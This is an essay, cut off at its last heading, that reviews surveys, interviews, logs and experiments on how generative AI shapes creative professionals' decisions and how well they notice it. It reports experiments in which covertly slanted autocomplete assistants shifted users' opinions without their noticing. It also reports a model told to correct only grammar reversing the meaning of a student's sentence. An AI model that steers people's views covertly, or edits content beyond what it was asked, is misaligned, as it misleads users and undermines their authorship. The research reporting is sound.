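Established professionals learned to judge work before the tools existed, and newcomers may not have. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) calls the contrast between the two groups the sharpest divide in its data. In the United States, 77% of people training for creative work called generative AI extremely or very important to their future career, while 46.2% of established creative professionals were likely to call it a threat to their profession.

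Adobe sells generative tools and creative software to both groups, and it gains if newcomers believe they need AI to be hired. The contrast is also weaker than it looks, because the two percentages come from different questions in separate surveys six months apart. A person can believe AI is both essential to a career and a threat to it.

Adobe's "entrants" are people who intend to move into a creative profession within 24 months, so they were predicting what a job they don't yet have will require. Of these, 93% are switching from other work, such as engineering or accounting, and more than half have no formal creative education.

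In GDC's survey, by contrast, older respondents used generative tools more than younger ones (46% against 34%), and upper management used them more than people in non-management jobs (47% against 29%). GDC also surveyed about 50 students, of whom 39% used the tools and 57% thought the tools were harming the industry. One design student in Illinois said that using AI while learning to make games "would run counter to my goals". Fifty students is a very small sample, but these results make it hard to describe newcomers in general as enthusiasts.

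How newcomers use the tools affects their judgment more than how much they like the tools. Some writers told Varanasi and colleagues in written answers that they had stopped working on half-developed skills because AI could fill the gap. Beginners who do the same will have little basis for rejecting a tool's output.

### What an honest answer leaves out

Some respondents have reason to under-report their use, because of stigma or a company ban. "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash," a game designer told GDC. Others may exaggerate their use, particularly if their employer expects enthusiasm.

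The two biases can be put into one equation. If u is the true share of users, h the share of users who hide it, and c the share of non-users who claim to use the tools, then

reported share = u × (1 − h) + (1 − u) × c

Misreporting could put the true share of users above or below GDC's 36%, as some invented rates illustrate. If a fifth of users hide their use and no non-users claim to use the tools, the true share is 45%. If no users hide their use but 5% of non-users claim to use the tools, it is about 33%. With both biases, it is about 41%, because they partly cancel out. Nobody knows the real rates, and they probably differ between professions, since an illustrator who risks being blacklisted has more reason to hide their use than a marketer does.

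A senior artist in Ukraine told GDC that AI is theft and said, "I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." This artist can truthfully report using AI on a survey, but that answer would look the same as one from someone who freely chose to use it.

Even a sincere and voluntary answer shows only which task someone used the tool for. Suppose two game writers both tick "research or brainstorming". One asks a chatbot for thirty names for a fishing village, dislikes them all and invents another. The other asks what the game should be about and spends two years making one of the suggestions. Both count towards the same 81%, although only the second writer used an idea from the chatbot.

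A survey could ask more specifically who or what first proposed the main idea of the last piece a person delivered, and how many alternatives the person considered. The answers would distinguish the two game writers if both remembered correctly, but after two years of work on an idea, the second may sincerely believe it was theirs from the start.

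## Professionals' accounts checked against other evidence

If a game writer believes that a chatbot's premise was her own, asking her again will not correct the mistake. Checking her account requires a second source, such as another professional's reading of it or a record of the conversation in which the idea first appeared. Researchers have tried both and found gaps between people's accounts and the second source, but the accounts and the second source often measured different things.

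### A chatbot interviews 125 creatives

In December 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI (Anthropic, 2025). A version of Claude conducted the interviews, which took about 10 to 15 minutes each. The interviewees included 125 creative professionals, of whom 48% were writers and 21% visual artists. Anthropic recruited the interviewees through platforms for paid online tasks, though all had a main job other than these tasks.

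All 125 professionals mentioned wanting to remain in control of their work. Anthropic reports that many also described moments when AI drove creative decisions, but doesn't say how many. One artist credited the AI with 60% of the ideas, and a musician reluctantly admitted that a plugin had "most of the control". But a writer of interactive gamebooks called the collaboration mostly an illusion and had rarely felt that the AI was driving the decisions. Others said they made every decision themselves.

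The artist and the musician did not contradict themselves, because a person can want control and lack it. That they admitted the tool's influence is some evidence that professionals can notice it. The concern extends beyond the arts. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a later set of interviews with Claude users in general, 21.9% worried about losing autonomy. One of them said of the boundary between person and tool that "it feels like Claude is drawing the line".

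Some of the creatives used the time they saved to look more closely at their work. A photographer whose turnaround fell from 12 weeks to about three made edits that they "may have missed before or not had time for". A web content writer went from 2,000 words a day to well over 5,000, which in an eight-hour day leaves less than six seconds per word, compared with about 14 before. The writer can still read every word, but has less time to check whether the claims are true.

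The interviewees knew that an AI was asking them about AI, which may have changed their answers. They also had a reason to stress their own role, since 70% of the creatives mentioned trying to manage their peers' judgment of AI use.

### Counting who acts in a sentence

In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the creatives' interviews, using transcripts released by Anthropic. They had noticed that some people seemed to hand over much of both the concept and the execution, yet said "I am fully in charge" when the interviewer asked who drove the decisions. They suspected self-deception, meaning that these people believed they were in charge partly because they wanted it to be true.

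They compared four parts of each interview. The person first described their job, then walked the interviewer through how AI fits into their process, then described a recent project, and finally said who or what drives the creative decisions. Software extracted short phrases consisting of a subject, a verb and usually an object. The researchers then labelled recurring phrases as human or AI agency, and left out unclear ones. "I make decision" counted as human. "I use AI" counted as AI agency, because the researchers attributed the working step to the system even though the grammatical subject is a person. For any part of the interviews,

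AI share = AI phrases / (AI phrases + human phrases)

Human phrases were more common than AI phrases in the job descriptions and when people said who drives the decisions. AI phrases were more common in the walkthroughs, and the project descriptions were mixed.

In a hypothetical example, whether an illustrator seems to play down AI depends on how the phrase "I use AI" is labelled. Suppose her walkthrough contains 12 labelled phrases. Six are "I use AI", three have AI as the subject, such as "AI suggests colours", and three are like "I choose version". Her answer about who drives the decisions contains two AI phrases and eight human ones, an AI share of 20%. If "I use AI" counts as an AI phrase, the walkthrough's share is 9/12, or 75%, and she seems to have played down the tool as soon as the question became uncomfortable. If it counts as human, the walkthrough's share is only 3/12, or 25%,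 and the drop almost disappears.

Neither label is right in every case, because "I use AI" can mean asking for a premise or removing a lamp post from a photograph. The wording of the interview questions also affects how people phrase their answers. People explaining how AI fits into their process will say a lot about using AI, whereas people asked "who or what is driving the creative decisions" will talk about decisions. An illustrator who used AI only to clean up scans could show the same shift. Researchers could test this by asking photographers the same questions about their cameras. If the "camera share" fell just as steeply, the wording of the questions would probably explain most of the drop.

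The project description makes a fairer comparison with the final answer because it covers a particular job, not only where AI fits in. Vintar and colleagues also scored a larger set of phrases by how similar their meaning was to typical human or AI phrases. By that measure, the project descriptions leaned towards human agency, as the final answers did, and only the walkthroughs leaned heavily towards AI. The method is crude, since the software may score "I use pencil" and "I use AI" as similar. Even so, the results suggest that people's descriptions of a real piece of work largely matched their answers about who was in charge.

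### Nine professionals read the interviews

A test with human raters avoided the grammar problem. Nine creative professionals, all but one with more than 25 years of experience, judged 120 of the interviews, mostly from their own or a similar field. They read the first three parts of each interview but not the answer about who drives the decisions, and used sliders to rate AI's contribution to ideation and to authorship. Ideation covered everything from the first idea to the execution, including the choice between good and bad options. Authorship meant who should be named as the work's creator.

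The mean AI contribution was 32 out of 100 for ideation and 24 for authorship. A quarter of the interviews scored 40 or more for authorship.

These scores can't show that the interviewees underestimated the tool, because nobody asked the interviewees for their own scores. Someone who contributed two-thirds of the ideation could fairly say they drive the decisions. Even a score of 40 for authorship leaves most of it with the person. The artist who said "60% AI" credited the tool with nearly twice the share of ideas that the raters did in an average interview.

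The raters also differed in how they understood the task. The rater for design gave AI zero for authorship every time, because AI cannot legally be an author. No rater had more than 18 interviews, so leaving out this rater's zeros could raise the authorship mean from 24.2 to at most about 28 (24.2 × 120 / 102). The rater for music thought that an AI-written title affected a song's authorship less than AI-written lyrics. Average ideation scores ranged from 6 in one field to 50 in another, but most fields had a single rater, so a high average could reflect a generous rater rather than heavy reliance on AI. None of the raters saw the works, and most found it hard to judge them from a description.

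The paper's example is a freelance photo editor whom the rater scored at 90 for both ideation and authorship. A client had asked the editor to add red bias tape, a narrow strip of fabric, to the back slit of a dress, along with an embroidered heart. The editor generated both with Photoshop's AI tools and, after some fiddling with the prompts, finished in 15 minutes instead of a couple of hours.

It seems unlikely that 90% of the ideation came from the software, because the client had already decided on the tape and the heart. The software did the rendering, and the editor decided when the result was good enough to send. In the answer that the rater did not see, the editor said that the pictures show real clothes for sale, so they have to be accurate and the prompts usually have to be very specific. The editor sometimes tried a vaguer prompt to see what came up, but only when there was "some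 wiggle room." Hiding this answer kept the editor's opinion from influencing the rater, but it also hid facts about the standard the editor applied.

The editor made a qualified claim to drive the decisions "most of the time". On the similarity scale from 0 (closest to AI) to 1 (closest to human), the editor's project description scored 0.592 and the answer about who drives the decisions scored 0.609. The editor's two accounts therefore agree closely with each other but not with the rater's judgment.

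### What self-deception would require

Vintar and colleagues conclude that their results "weakly support" the view that creative professionals frequently underestimate AI's contribution. To establish self-deception, they would have to show that a person's belief is false and that the person holds it because they want it to be true. The interviews show a motive, since everyone wanted control. Checking whether a belief is false would require evidence from the work itself, such as the drafts, rejected versions and prompts, and the researchers had none of these.

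At least three other explanations fit the same transcripts. One is that people may know what the tool did and prefer not to say so. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025) describes an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which writers attribute generated text to the AI but don't say so publicly. The creatives had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and many worried about their peers, so some may have been cautious.

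People may also remember their own work better than anyone else's, as psychologists have long observed among human collaborators. An illustrator may remember the afternoon she spent repainting a hand but forget the few seconds the tool took to produce the composition. Her account would then be wrong even if she had no wish to be in control.

The third possibility is that "control" means the power to refuse. An art director who rejects forty covers and accepts the next one controls the cover in this sense, without having had the idea for it. A rater who asks where the idea came from will give that art director a low score, and both can be right because they mean different things by "control".

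There is some reason to suspect self-deception, though. The writers Carrera and colleagues studied valued sliders that had no effect on the text, so a feeling of control can be mistaken. Experiments on felt ownership test such feelings more directly. But the transcripts aren't enough to tell how often working professionals make this mistake.

### Augmentation and automation

Anthropic compared how a general workforce sample of 1,000 people described their use of AI with its latest analysis of Claude conversations at the time. In the sample, 65% described AI's main role as augmentation, in which the AI works with the person on a task, and 35% as automation, in which the AI does the task. In the conversations, 47% of tasks were augmentation and 49% were automation, and the company could not classify the rest.

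These are not figures for creatives, and the 18-point gap does not mean that 18% of people gave a false account. One figure counts people by their main use, while the other counts tasks. Suppose that everyone has equally many conversations, that the 65% who mainly augment do so in 60% of theirs, and that the other 35% do so in 23% of theirs. Then

0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.23 ≈ 0.47

and everyone has told the truth. The interviewees were also different people from the Claude users in the earlier analysis, and some may have used other companies' tools for their more collaborative work.

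Anthropic acknowledges that people may edit the output after the chat ends. If a copywriter asks for a product description, pastes it into a document and spends an hour rewriting it, the log contains only one instruction and one finished text, so the task looks like automation. For such editing to explain the whole 18-point gap, about 37% of the tasks classed as automated (18/49) would have to involve substantial work outside the chat. That seems plausible for marketing copy and less so for translating a menu, but it can't be checked from the logs.

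The categories also fit creative judgment badly. In its March usage report, Anthropic (2026) counts directive requests and feedback loops as automation, and task iteration, validation and learning as augmentation. Its example of a feedback loop is a person who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. That person has read a draft, found the tone wrong and sent it back, as an art director might. Asking how a sonnet works counts as augmentation because it is learning, although the exchange may not involve any decision about a poem.

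The gap also depends on the month. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported 57% augmentation in the first analysis, published in February 2025. The marketing news site PPC Land gives 52% for November 2025 and 53% for February 2026. Comparing the interviewees' 65% with the November figure reduces the gap from 18 points to 13.

In the March report, Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to iterate on their work and much less likely to give a simple instruction and take the result. This is some evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people complacent. But the comparison leaves out people who tried Claude and left, and early adopters may always have worked differently.

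Linking each person's survey answers to their own conversations removes the difference in samples. Anthropic (2026) did this in its June report for about 9,700 users, again from all kinds of jobs. Those who delegated more said they were learning at about the same rate as everyone else, though this is their own assessment and skills can decline unnoticed. The reported survey questions were about jobs, learning and what AI can do, so the answers don't show who made the decisions in a particular piece of work. A similar study of illustrators or novelists could include that question.

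### What people ask for after the first draft

Conversation logs are better at showing what people request. In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) studied writing sessions from 2023 and 2024, 250,000 with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing what they typed.

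After the first answer, users most often restated or expanded their request, asked questions, asked for more options, added material or changed the style. People who wanted a catchy title or product name tended to ask for more options. A seller of handmade shoes, for example, got one subject line for a marketing email and asked for ten others. People writing letters and job applications added facts that only they knew, and people writing fiction added plot. Users explicitly praised or complained about the result in only a few per cent of sessions, so the logs seldom show whether they liked it.

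Mysore and colleagues write that users refine the text "rather than passively accepting output". This conclusion is almost inevitable because they kept only sessions with at least two messages from the user, which excludes anyone who asked once, copied the answer and left. The filters for length and for English together removed about 86% of the Bing sessions. They do not report how many sessions each filter removed, and many of the removed sessions were not about writing.

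A conversation with only one message may still be part of a longer revision. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat for near-identical story prompts and linked each one to the most similar earlier prompt. This produced 24,291 "edit trees", each showing how a story request changed and branched. In 94.2% of the links, the earlier prompt was in a different conversation, so a researcher who read each conversation separately would have missed the connection. The study covered only prompts that people edited and sent again, and left out requests made within a conversation, such as "make it about a cat". The figure is therefore not the share of all revision that single conversations miss.

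By the study's count, about 40% of the edits in these trees concerned the plot and 15% only the wording of the prompt. Many of these users, then, kept returning to decisions about what happens in the story. But in 600 trees with at least three revisions in a row, the final stories used only slightly more distinctive vocabulary than the first ones. This is a narrow measure, because a story can come much closer to what its author wanted without containing any unusual words.

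*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) describes one user's revisions in detail. The user asked for a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to prevent her parents' forced marriage. Forty-three minutes later, the user sent the prompt again, adding a magical scarf, a mother at the same school and a request for dialogue. Nine days later, the user had changed the school and made another character's father a murderer. These examples come from more than 30 similar conversations.

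The user clearly supplied much of the plot, and a log is far better evidence of this than a memory would be. But the log doesn't show why the user kept going. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some such users are dissatisfied with the story, while many enjoy reading endless versions of it. Users who continue for enjoyment may never reject anything.

A long conversation can also be a sign of trouble. In the pilot study *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported failure in 30% of the conversations with follow-up prompts and 12% of those without. They followed up in 69.2% of writing and editing conversations but only 30.8% of brainstorming ones. A person who leaves after one list of ideas may have found nothing useful, or may have adopted the first idea on the list. The log looks the same in both cases, but the second matters more for creative judgment.

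Most of this evidence comes from people whose occupations nobody recorded. Gupta and colleagues mainly describe readers who make stories for themselves, and 43.5% of the story prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues collected were sexual or otherwise explicit. According to the June report, only 13% of the Claude conversations that produced creative writing were for work, and those mostly produced short video scripts, screenplays and speeches. Professionals may also apply a different standard. Deshmukh and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional writers removed clichés from generated paragraphs, whereas WildChat's users seem to enjoy clichés.

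About two-thirds of ChatGPT writing requests for work of all kinds concerned existing text, according to a summary of a large study of messages by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Deming, who co-wrote the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that these requests included "cutting 1,000 words down to 800" and translating. A writer who supplies the thousand words has already made most of the decisions, unless a chatbot wrote the text earlier.

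The choice of software can change the division of work even when the product is the same. In its June report, Anthropic found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in its chat products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, and that 81% of these conversations were for work. In Claude Code, which is made mainly for programmers and carries out long tasks on its own, the median session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. The difference may partly reflect who uses each program, and one prompt can contain a detailed brief. Researchers can see at least some of a writer's objections in a 13-round conversation, but they can't tell from a single-prompt log whether the writer published the draft at once or spent hours rewriting it.

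## Experiments on how suggestions change decisions

Logs record what a writer asked for and received, but not what the writer would have written without the tool. Experiments can estimate the difference by randomly assigning people to work with or without the tool. Researchers can also ask participants whether it affected them. Their awareness matters because an illustrator has no reason to reconsider a copied pose if she believes it was her own.

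### The range of ideas

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an image generator helps people avoid fixation, the tendency to stay close to an example they have seen. In May 2023, 60 students with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as possible for a kind, caring chatbot. The brief included an example, a cute robot with 14 countable features. A third of the students worked without help, a third could search Google for images, and a third used Midjourney V4.

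When the researchers' estimates are converted into feature counts, a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of the example's 14 features without help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. So Midjourney did not reduce copying from the example. But image search had nearly the same effect, and the difference between the two is well within the margin of uncertainty, so most of the harm may come from looking at finished pictures of any kind. The evidence that Midjourney users had fewer or less original ideas is also weak. For an average sketch in the unaided group, 86% of the other participants had drawn nothing similar, compared with 83% in the Midjourney group.

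The fixation often began before Midjourney had produced anything. Of the 117 prompts, 44% contained a word from the brief and 57% contained "robot" or "chatbot" (or "chatbox"). Midjourney then produced humanoid robots in 44% of its images, and people drew robots. One participant avoided robots by typing "goddess", but then drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled the generated ones. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Their score does not capture it, because a woman's face has little in common with the example.

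Participants said they had tried not to copy the example, but their scores suggest they copied it anyway. They were more aware of the tool's influence than of the example's. One said of Midjourney's pictures that he would "just kind of copy it and then tweak it".

In the best-known experiment on stories, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 online participants to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some wrote alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Access to five ideas raised scores for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable the story was, by 9.0%. Writers who did best on a word-association test gained almost nothing. The stories written with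 access to AI ideas were also less varied as a group.

The stories written with access to AI were also more alike. Software turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored its similarity to the others from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories.

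The writers rated their own stories about equally novel with or without AI. They could not have noticed the convergence, because each saw only one story.

An invented example shows how stories can improve one by one and still become more alike. Suppose unaided writers choose evenly among 50 premises, so that two of them pick the same one 2% of the time. Then half of the writers start choosing from five of those premises that a chatbot keeps suggesting. Each of the five now attracts 11% of all writers, and each of the other 45 attracts 1%. The chance that two writers match is

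5 × 0.11² + 45 × 0.01² = 0.065, or 6.5%.

Every writer who took a suggestion may have a better premise, but only someone who reads many submissions, such as an editor, could see that the overlap between them has more than tripled.

Later evidence also points to a loss of diversity but suggests that it is smaller than it first seemed. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled earlier experiments and put the loss at 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect, but one based on only six results from four studies. De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026) drew on 61 results from 19 studies and found a small, statistically significant effect.

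The convergence also depends on the set-up. It can disappear when writers receive ideas from ten different AI personas, according to *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), or when the AI asks questions, according to *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025).

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), better prompting made GPT-4o's product ideas much more varied, though people without AI still produced the most varied ones. Diversity fell sharply when each session generated only one idea. Ordinary use probably resembles this set-up, one of the worst for diversity, as when fifty illustrators each open a new chat and ask for one idea.

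### Is early ideation the safe stage?

Many professionals treat early ideas as the safest thing to hand over, because everything can still change. Experiments with designers, reported in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, partly support this view. The researchers recruited 120 working designers to make an advertisement for a farm product from a poor rural area, and randomly assigned them to use Midjourney V6.1 for ideation only, implementation only, both stages or neither. Three design professionals then rated the work from each stage on a scale from 1 to 7.

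Using AI for ideation raised novelty by about 2.7 points and added 12 minutes. Using it only for implementation did not clearly improve creativity and added almost 15 minutes. An earlier experiment with 192 students and an older model, Stable Diffusion, found the same pattern among design students, but students from other subjects did benefit from using AI for implementation.

Some of the early lead may reflect the polish of generated drafts more than their ideas. While finishing the work, the professionals who had AI only for ideation improved their novelty score by 1.1 points less than the control group did, so their final lead was about 1.6 points, which is still large.

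This result is compatible with Doshi and Hauser's, because the raters judged how good each advertisement was, not how much the advertisements resembled one another. A tool can improve every piece while making them more alike. The result is harder to reconcile with the avatar experiment, since the designers who used AI for ideation tried about twice as many ideas (3.7 against 1.9). Midjourney had improved between the two experiments, and most of the students who sketched avatars had probably never worked to a client's brief. But whether or not they used AI, the designers usually took only one idea into the next stage, so they had already dropped the alternatives that they could in theory have revised later.

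Designers noticed the tool least during ideation. In a questionnaire, those who had AI only for ideation described the job as about as close to their usual routine as the control group did, while those who used it in implementation said the work clearly differed from their routine. An illustrator may feel that she is working normally when she picks a composition from four attractive images, but she knows the software is interfering when she spends 15 minutes trying to make it draw a sleeve correctly.

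The researchers attribute the time lost in implementation to expertise fixation, the tendency of experts to cling to their own methods. Screen recordings show that professionals with AI in that stage made 16.3 revisions on average, compared with 13.0 in the control group. But experts would also revise more if they had seen more faults in the tool's output, and the recordings can't show which explanation is right.

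Using a tool for early ideation therefore makes sense when the aim is to improve a single piece, especially if the brief already settles what the piece must do. The early choice still needs attention, because it affects everything that follows and the tool's part in it is easy to overlook.

### Deciding that a picture is finished

Tools also affect when people stop working on a piece. In August and September 2024, Chen, Gong and colleagues had 219 people each illustrate two passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes per picture (*Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, 2025). Everyone made the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 could use Tiamat, a Chinese image generator, and the other 51 again worked without it. Chen and colleagues call the participants professional illustrators, but their average age was about 23 and only about a quarter had ever held a full-time job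 in art or design.

Experts scored snapshots of the pictures taken every 15 minutes. With AI, the pictures averaged 53 points out of 100 after 15 minutes, a level the same people needed an hour to reach without it. After about an hour, further work with AI brought no measurable improvement. Access to the tool shortened the work by 24 minutes on average. The final pictures were only slightly better, a difference that could be due to chance.

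The researchers stress that 36% of the illustrators made a worse picture with AI than without it. That figure alone doesn't show harm, because if the tool had no effect, about half of the second pictures would probably be worse than the first. The data on when illustrators stopped are more informative. They were more likely to stop when the previous 15 minutes had brought little improvement, and equally so with and without AI. They seem to have kept the same rule, but the tool made them reach the stopping point sooner.

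The rule is reasonable, but it doesn't test whether the picture meets the brief. A picture can stop improving while the woman in it still has the wrong number of fingers. The illustrators knew they had stopped early, but the experiment doesn't show whether those with worse pictures knew their pictures were worse.

Chen and colleagues also report that AI did not make the pictures more alike. To measure this, they had software write a one-sentence caption for each picture and compared the captions. Two pictures with the same lighting and layout could have quite different captions, so the method may miss similarities that an art director would notice first.

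### Opinions that arrive with the suggestions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans recruited online wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had secretly set it to either favour or criticise social media.

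The posts moved towards the assistant's side by about half a standard deviation, even though participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. The tool also affected what they said in a survey afterwards. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. This shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The survey came soon after the writing, so it didn't measure whether the change lasted.

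Most participants did not notice the assistant's slant, especially when it matched their own view. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed also filtered the suggestions more, accepting fewer of them, but only about 20% of them thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

Some of the same researchers repeated the test with 2,582 people. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) again found that opinions moved towards the AI's position and that most participants were unaware of it. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). By the time the study appeared in a journal in March 2026, the team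 had also tried warning participants beforehand and debriefing them afterwards. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News that neither reduced the shift (*AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*). People who know that a tool is biased may still not recognise the bias in a particular sentence.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation, though the study was not designed to prove cause and effect. Writers notice a suggestion, accept it partly because they feel they could refuse, and then rephrase it using their own tone and experiences, so the AI's framing becomes part of reasoning that sounds like theirs. This is a problem for novelists who regard editing as their source of control. A novelist can rewrite every sentence of a generated scene in which a daughter forgives her father without asking whether she should. However, these experiments tested opinions on public issues, and a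 novelist may have firmer views about a character than most people have about social media.

### Style and meaning

Suggestions that don't promote an opinion can also change how people write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 Indian and American participants did writing tasks designed to bring out their cultural practices and values, some with AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western patterns and saved the American participants more effort than the Indian participants. The evidence comes from writing logs and finished essays, which can't show whether the Indian participants noticed the change.

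In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether writers can avoid these effects by writing the text themselves and asking only for corrections. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students had written the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them using comments from a human expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to three commercial models, including GPT-5 mini, and compared the results with the students' revisions.

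The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly went in the same direction. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to correct only the grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed.

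The expert's comments also covered claims and evidence, so they conflicted with the instruction to fix only the grammar. This conflict probably doesn't explain the changes, because the models shifted the essays' emotional tone even more without the comments. All three models were among their makers' smaller ones, and a stronger model might follow the instruction better. No author reviewed the edits, so the experiment doesn't show how many a careful writer would catch. Anyone who compared the two versions would see the reversed sentence, but a writer who trusts a "grammar check" may not compare them.

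Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial with 100 online participants, who wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five of them, chosen at random, got access to GPT-4o mini. About half of these used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without access. The rest let it write much of the text, and their essays were 69% more likely than unaided ones to take no side.

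That figure doesn't prove that the tool removed their opinions, because the participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong view about money may have been happier to let a chatbot write the essay.

Noticing a tool's influence helps only if the person minds it enough to act. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than unaided writers rated theirs, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. The New Zealand designers who settled for "passable" work behaved similarly.

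### Who feels like the author

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants. People did not feel that they owned or had written AI-generated text, but they did not publicly credit the AI either. This was true whether or not the text was tailored to them. The more influence they had on the text, the more they felt it was theirs.

The gap between what participants felt and what they declared also appeared when they believed that a human ghostwriter had written the text. They were more willing to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter than to AI, and the gap was even larger. Politicians and celebrities have long put their names on text that others wrote. This is a disclosure problem, and closer review of the text would not fix it.

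The feeling of ownership at least rose with real influence in these studies, unlike the sense of control that writers got from Autowrite's sliders.

### Working without the tool afterwards

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found no evidence that using a language model taught people to have better ideas. If it had, people might give up some control now and judge better later. The paper reports two preregistered experiments with 1,100 participants, one on divergent thinking (producing many different ideas) and one on convergent thinking (refining them). Some participants had a language model's help in the first rounds, and after a delay everyone did the same type of task alone.

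People performed better while they had the help, but not afterwards. This is evidence that they learned little, not that they lost skill, since skill built over twenty years is unlikely to fade in one session. The study of endoscopists whose polyp detection rate fell after three months of working with AI is closer to a test of skill loss, but detecting polyps is not creative work. There seem to be no comparable trials that follow illustrators or novelists for months.

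Chen and colleagues' results suggest one way a decline in drawing skill could go unnoticed. Among illustrators who never had AI, those who drew better first pictures tended to draw better second ones (a correlation of 0.43). Among those who used AI for the second picture, the correlation was 0.13. This difference is at the edge of what chance could produce. If it is real, results depend less on a person's own drawing when the tool does much of the work, so an illustrator whose drawing is getting worse would see little sign of it in the finished pictures.

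### Why experts may respond differently

The table shows who took part in the main experiments and what they noticed.

| Decision | Experiment | Participants | Tool | Did they notice the influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which avatars to draw | Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues | 60 students | Midjourney V4 | Partly; some admitted copying its images |
| What story to tell | Doshi and Hauser | 293 people online | GPT-4 | No; each saw only their own story |
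| Which design idea to develop | *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* | 120 working designers | Midjourney V6.1 | Their routine felt unchanged |
| When to stop drawing | Chen and colleagues | 219 people, mostly young artists | Tiamat, 2024 | They knew they had stopped early, but perhaps not what it cost |
| What opinion to express | *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* | 1,506 people online | Autocomplete, published 2023 | Mostly not |
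| How much of an essay to hand over | Abdulhai and colleagues | 100 people online | GPT-4o mini | Heavy users missed their own voice but were still satisfied |

Only one of these experiments was limited to working professionals. Most of the others gave people a task they had not chosen and had no existing standard for judging. Doshi and Hauser assigned each writer a topic at random, so almost any decent idea was better than none. A novelist halfway through a series can quickly reject the same idea because it doesn't fit her heroine's character.

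Participants' motivation also differs from that of professionals. Doshi and Hauser paid no bonus for a good story, and someone on a fixed fee for a short task earns nothing extra by rejecting the first suggestion. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) compared rewards for originality with rewards for technical quality. AI users who earned more for being original wrote more varied stories, with modestly lower technical quality. For people without AI, the type of reward made little difference to variety. Some of the sameness in earlier experiments may therefore have come from participants who had no reason to be different, whereas an illustrator who gets work because of a distinctive style has a strong one. But when Chen and colleagues offered prizes of up to 10,000 RMB, most of the illustrators who could use AI still worked for less time than before.

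Expertise does not always prevent fixation. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* cites studies of expert chess players who chose a familiar five-step win when an unfamiliar three-step one was available. The players often believed they were still searching for something better.

Having a reputation to protect doesn't always help either. Abdulhai and colleagues compared peer reviews at a leading machine learning conference, where senior colleagues can see who wrote each one. Reviews that a detection program classed as AI-generated gave scores a full point higher on average than human reviews and focused less on whether the research was clear and significant. The reviewers who submitted them had broken the conference's rules, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts who use the tools carefully.

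*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier research for testing only a few fixed combinations of tool, task and users. In practice, a professional may switch between three programs in an afternoon, or use none of them until the sketch is done.

Time pressure could make professionals behave more like the online participants, because a painter who has to deliver three or four concept drawings a day has less time to apply her own standard, however good it is. In the social media experiment, people who finished their post in under 160 seconds moved almost twice as far towards the assistant's opinion as those who took four to six minutes. The researchers did not assign the writing times, so the faster writers may have differed in other ways, and even the slower writers shifted.

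## Published works in which AI material passed review

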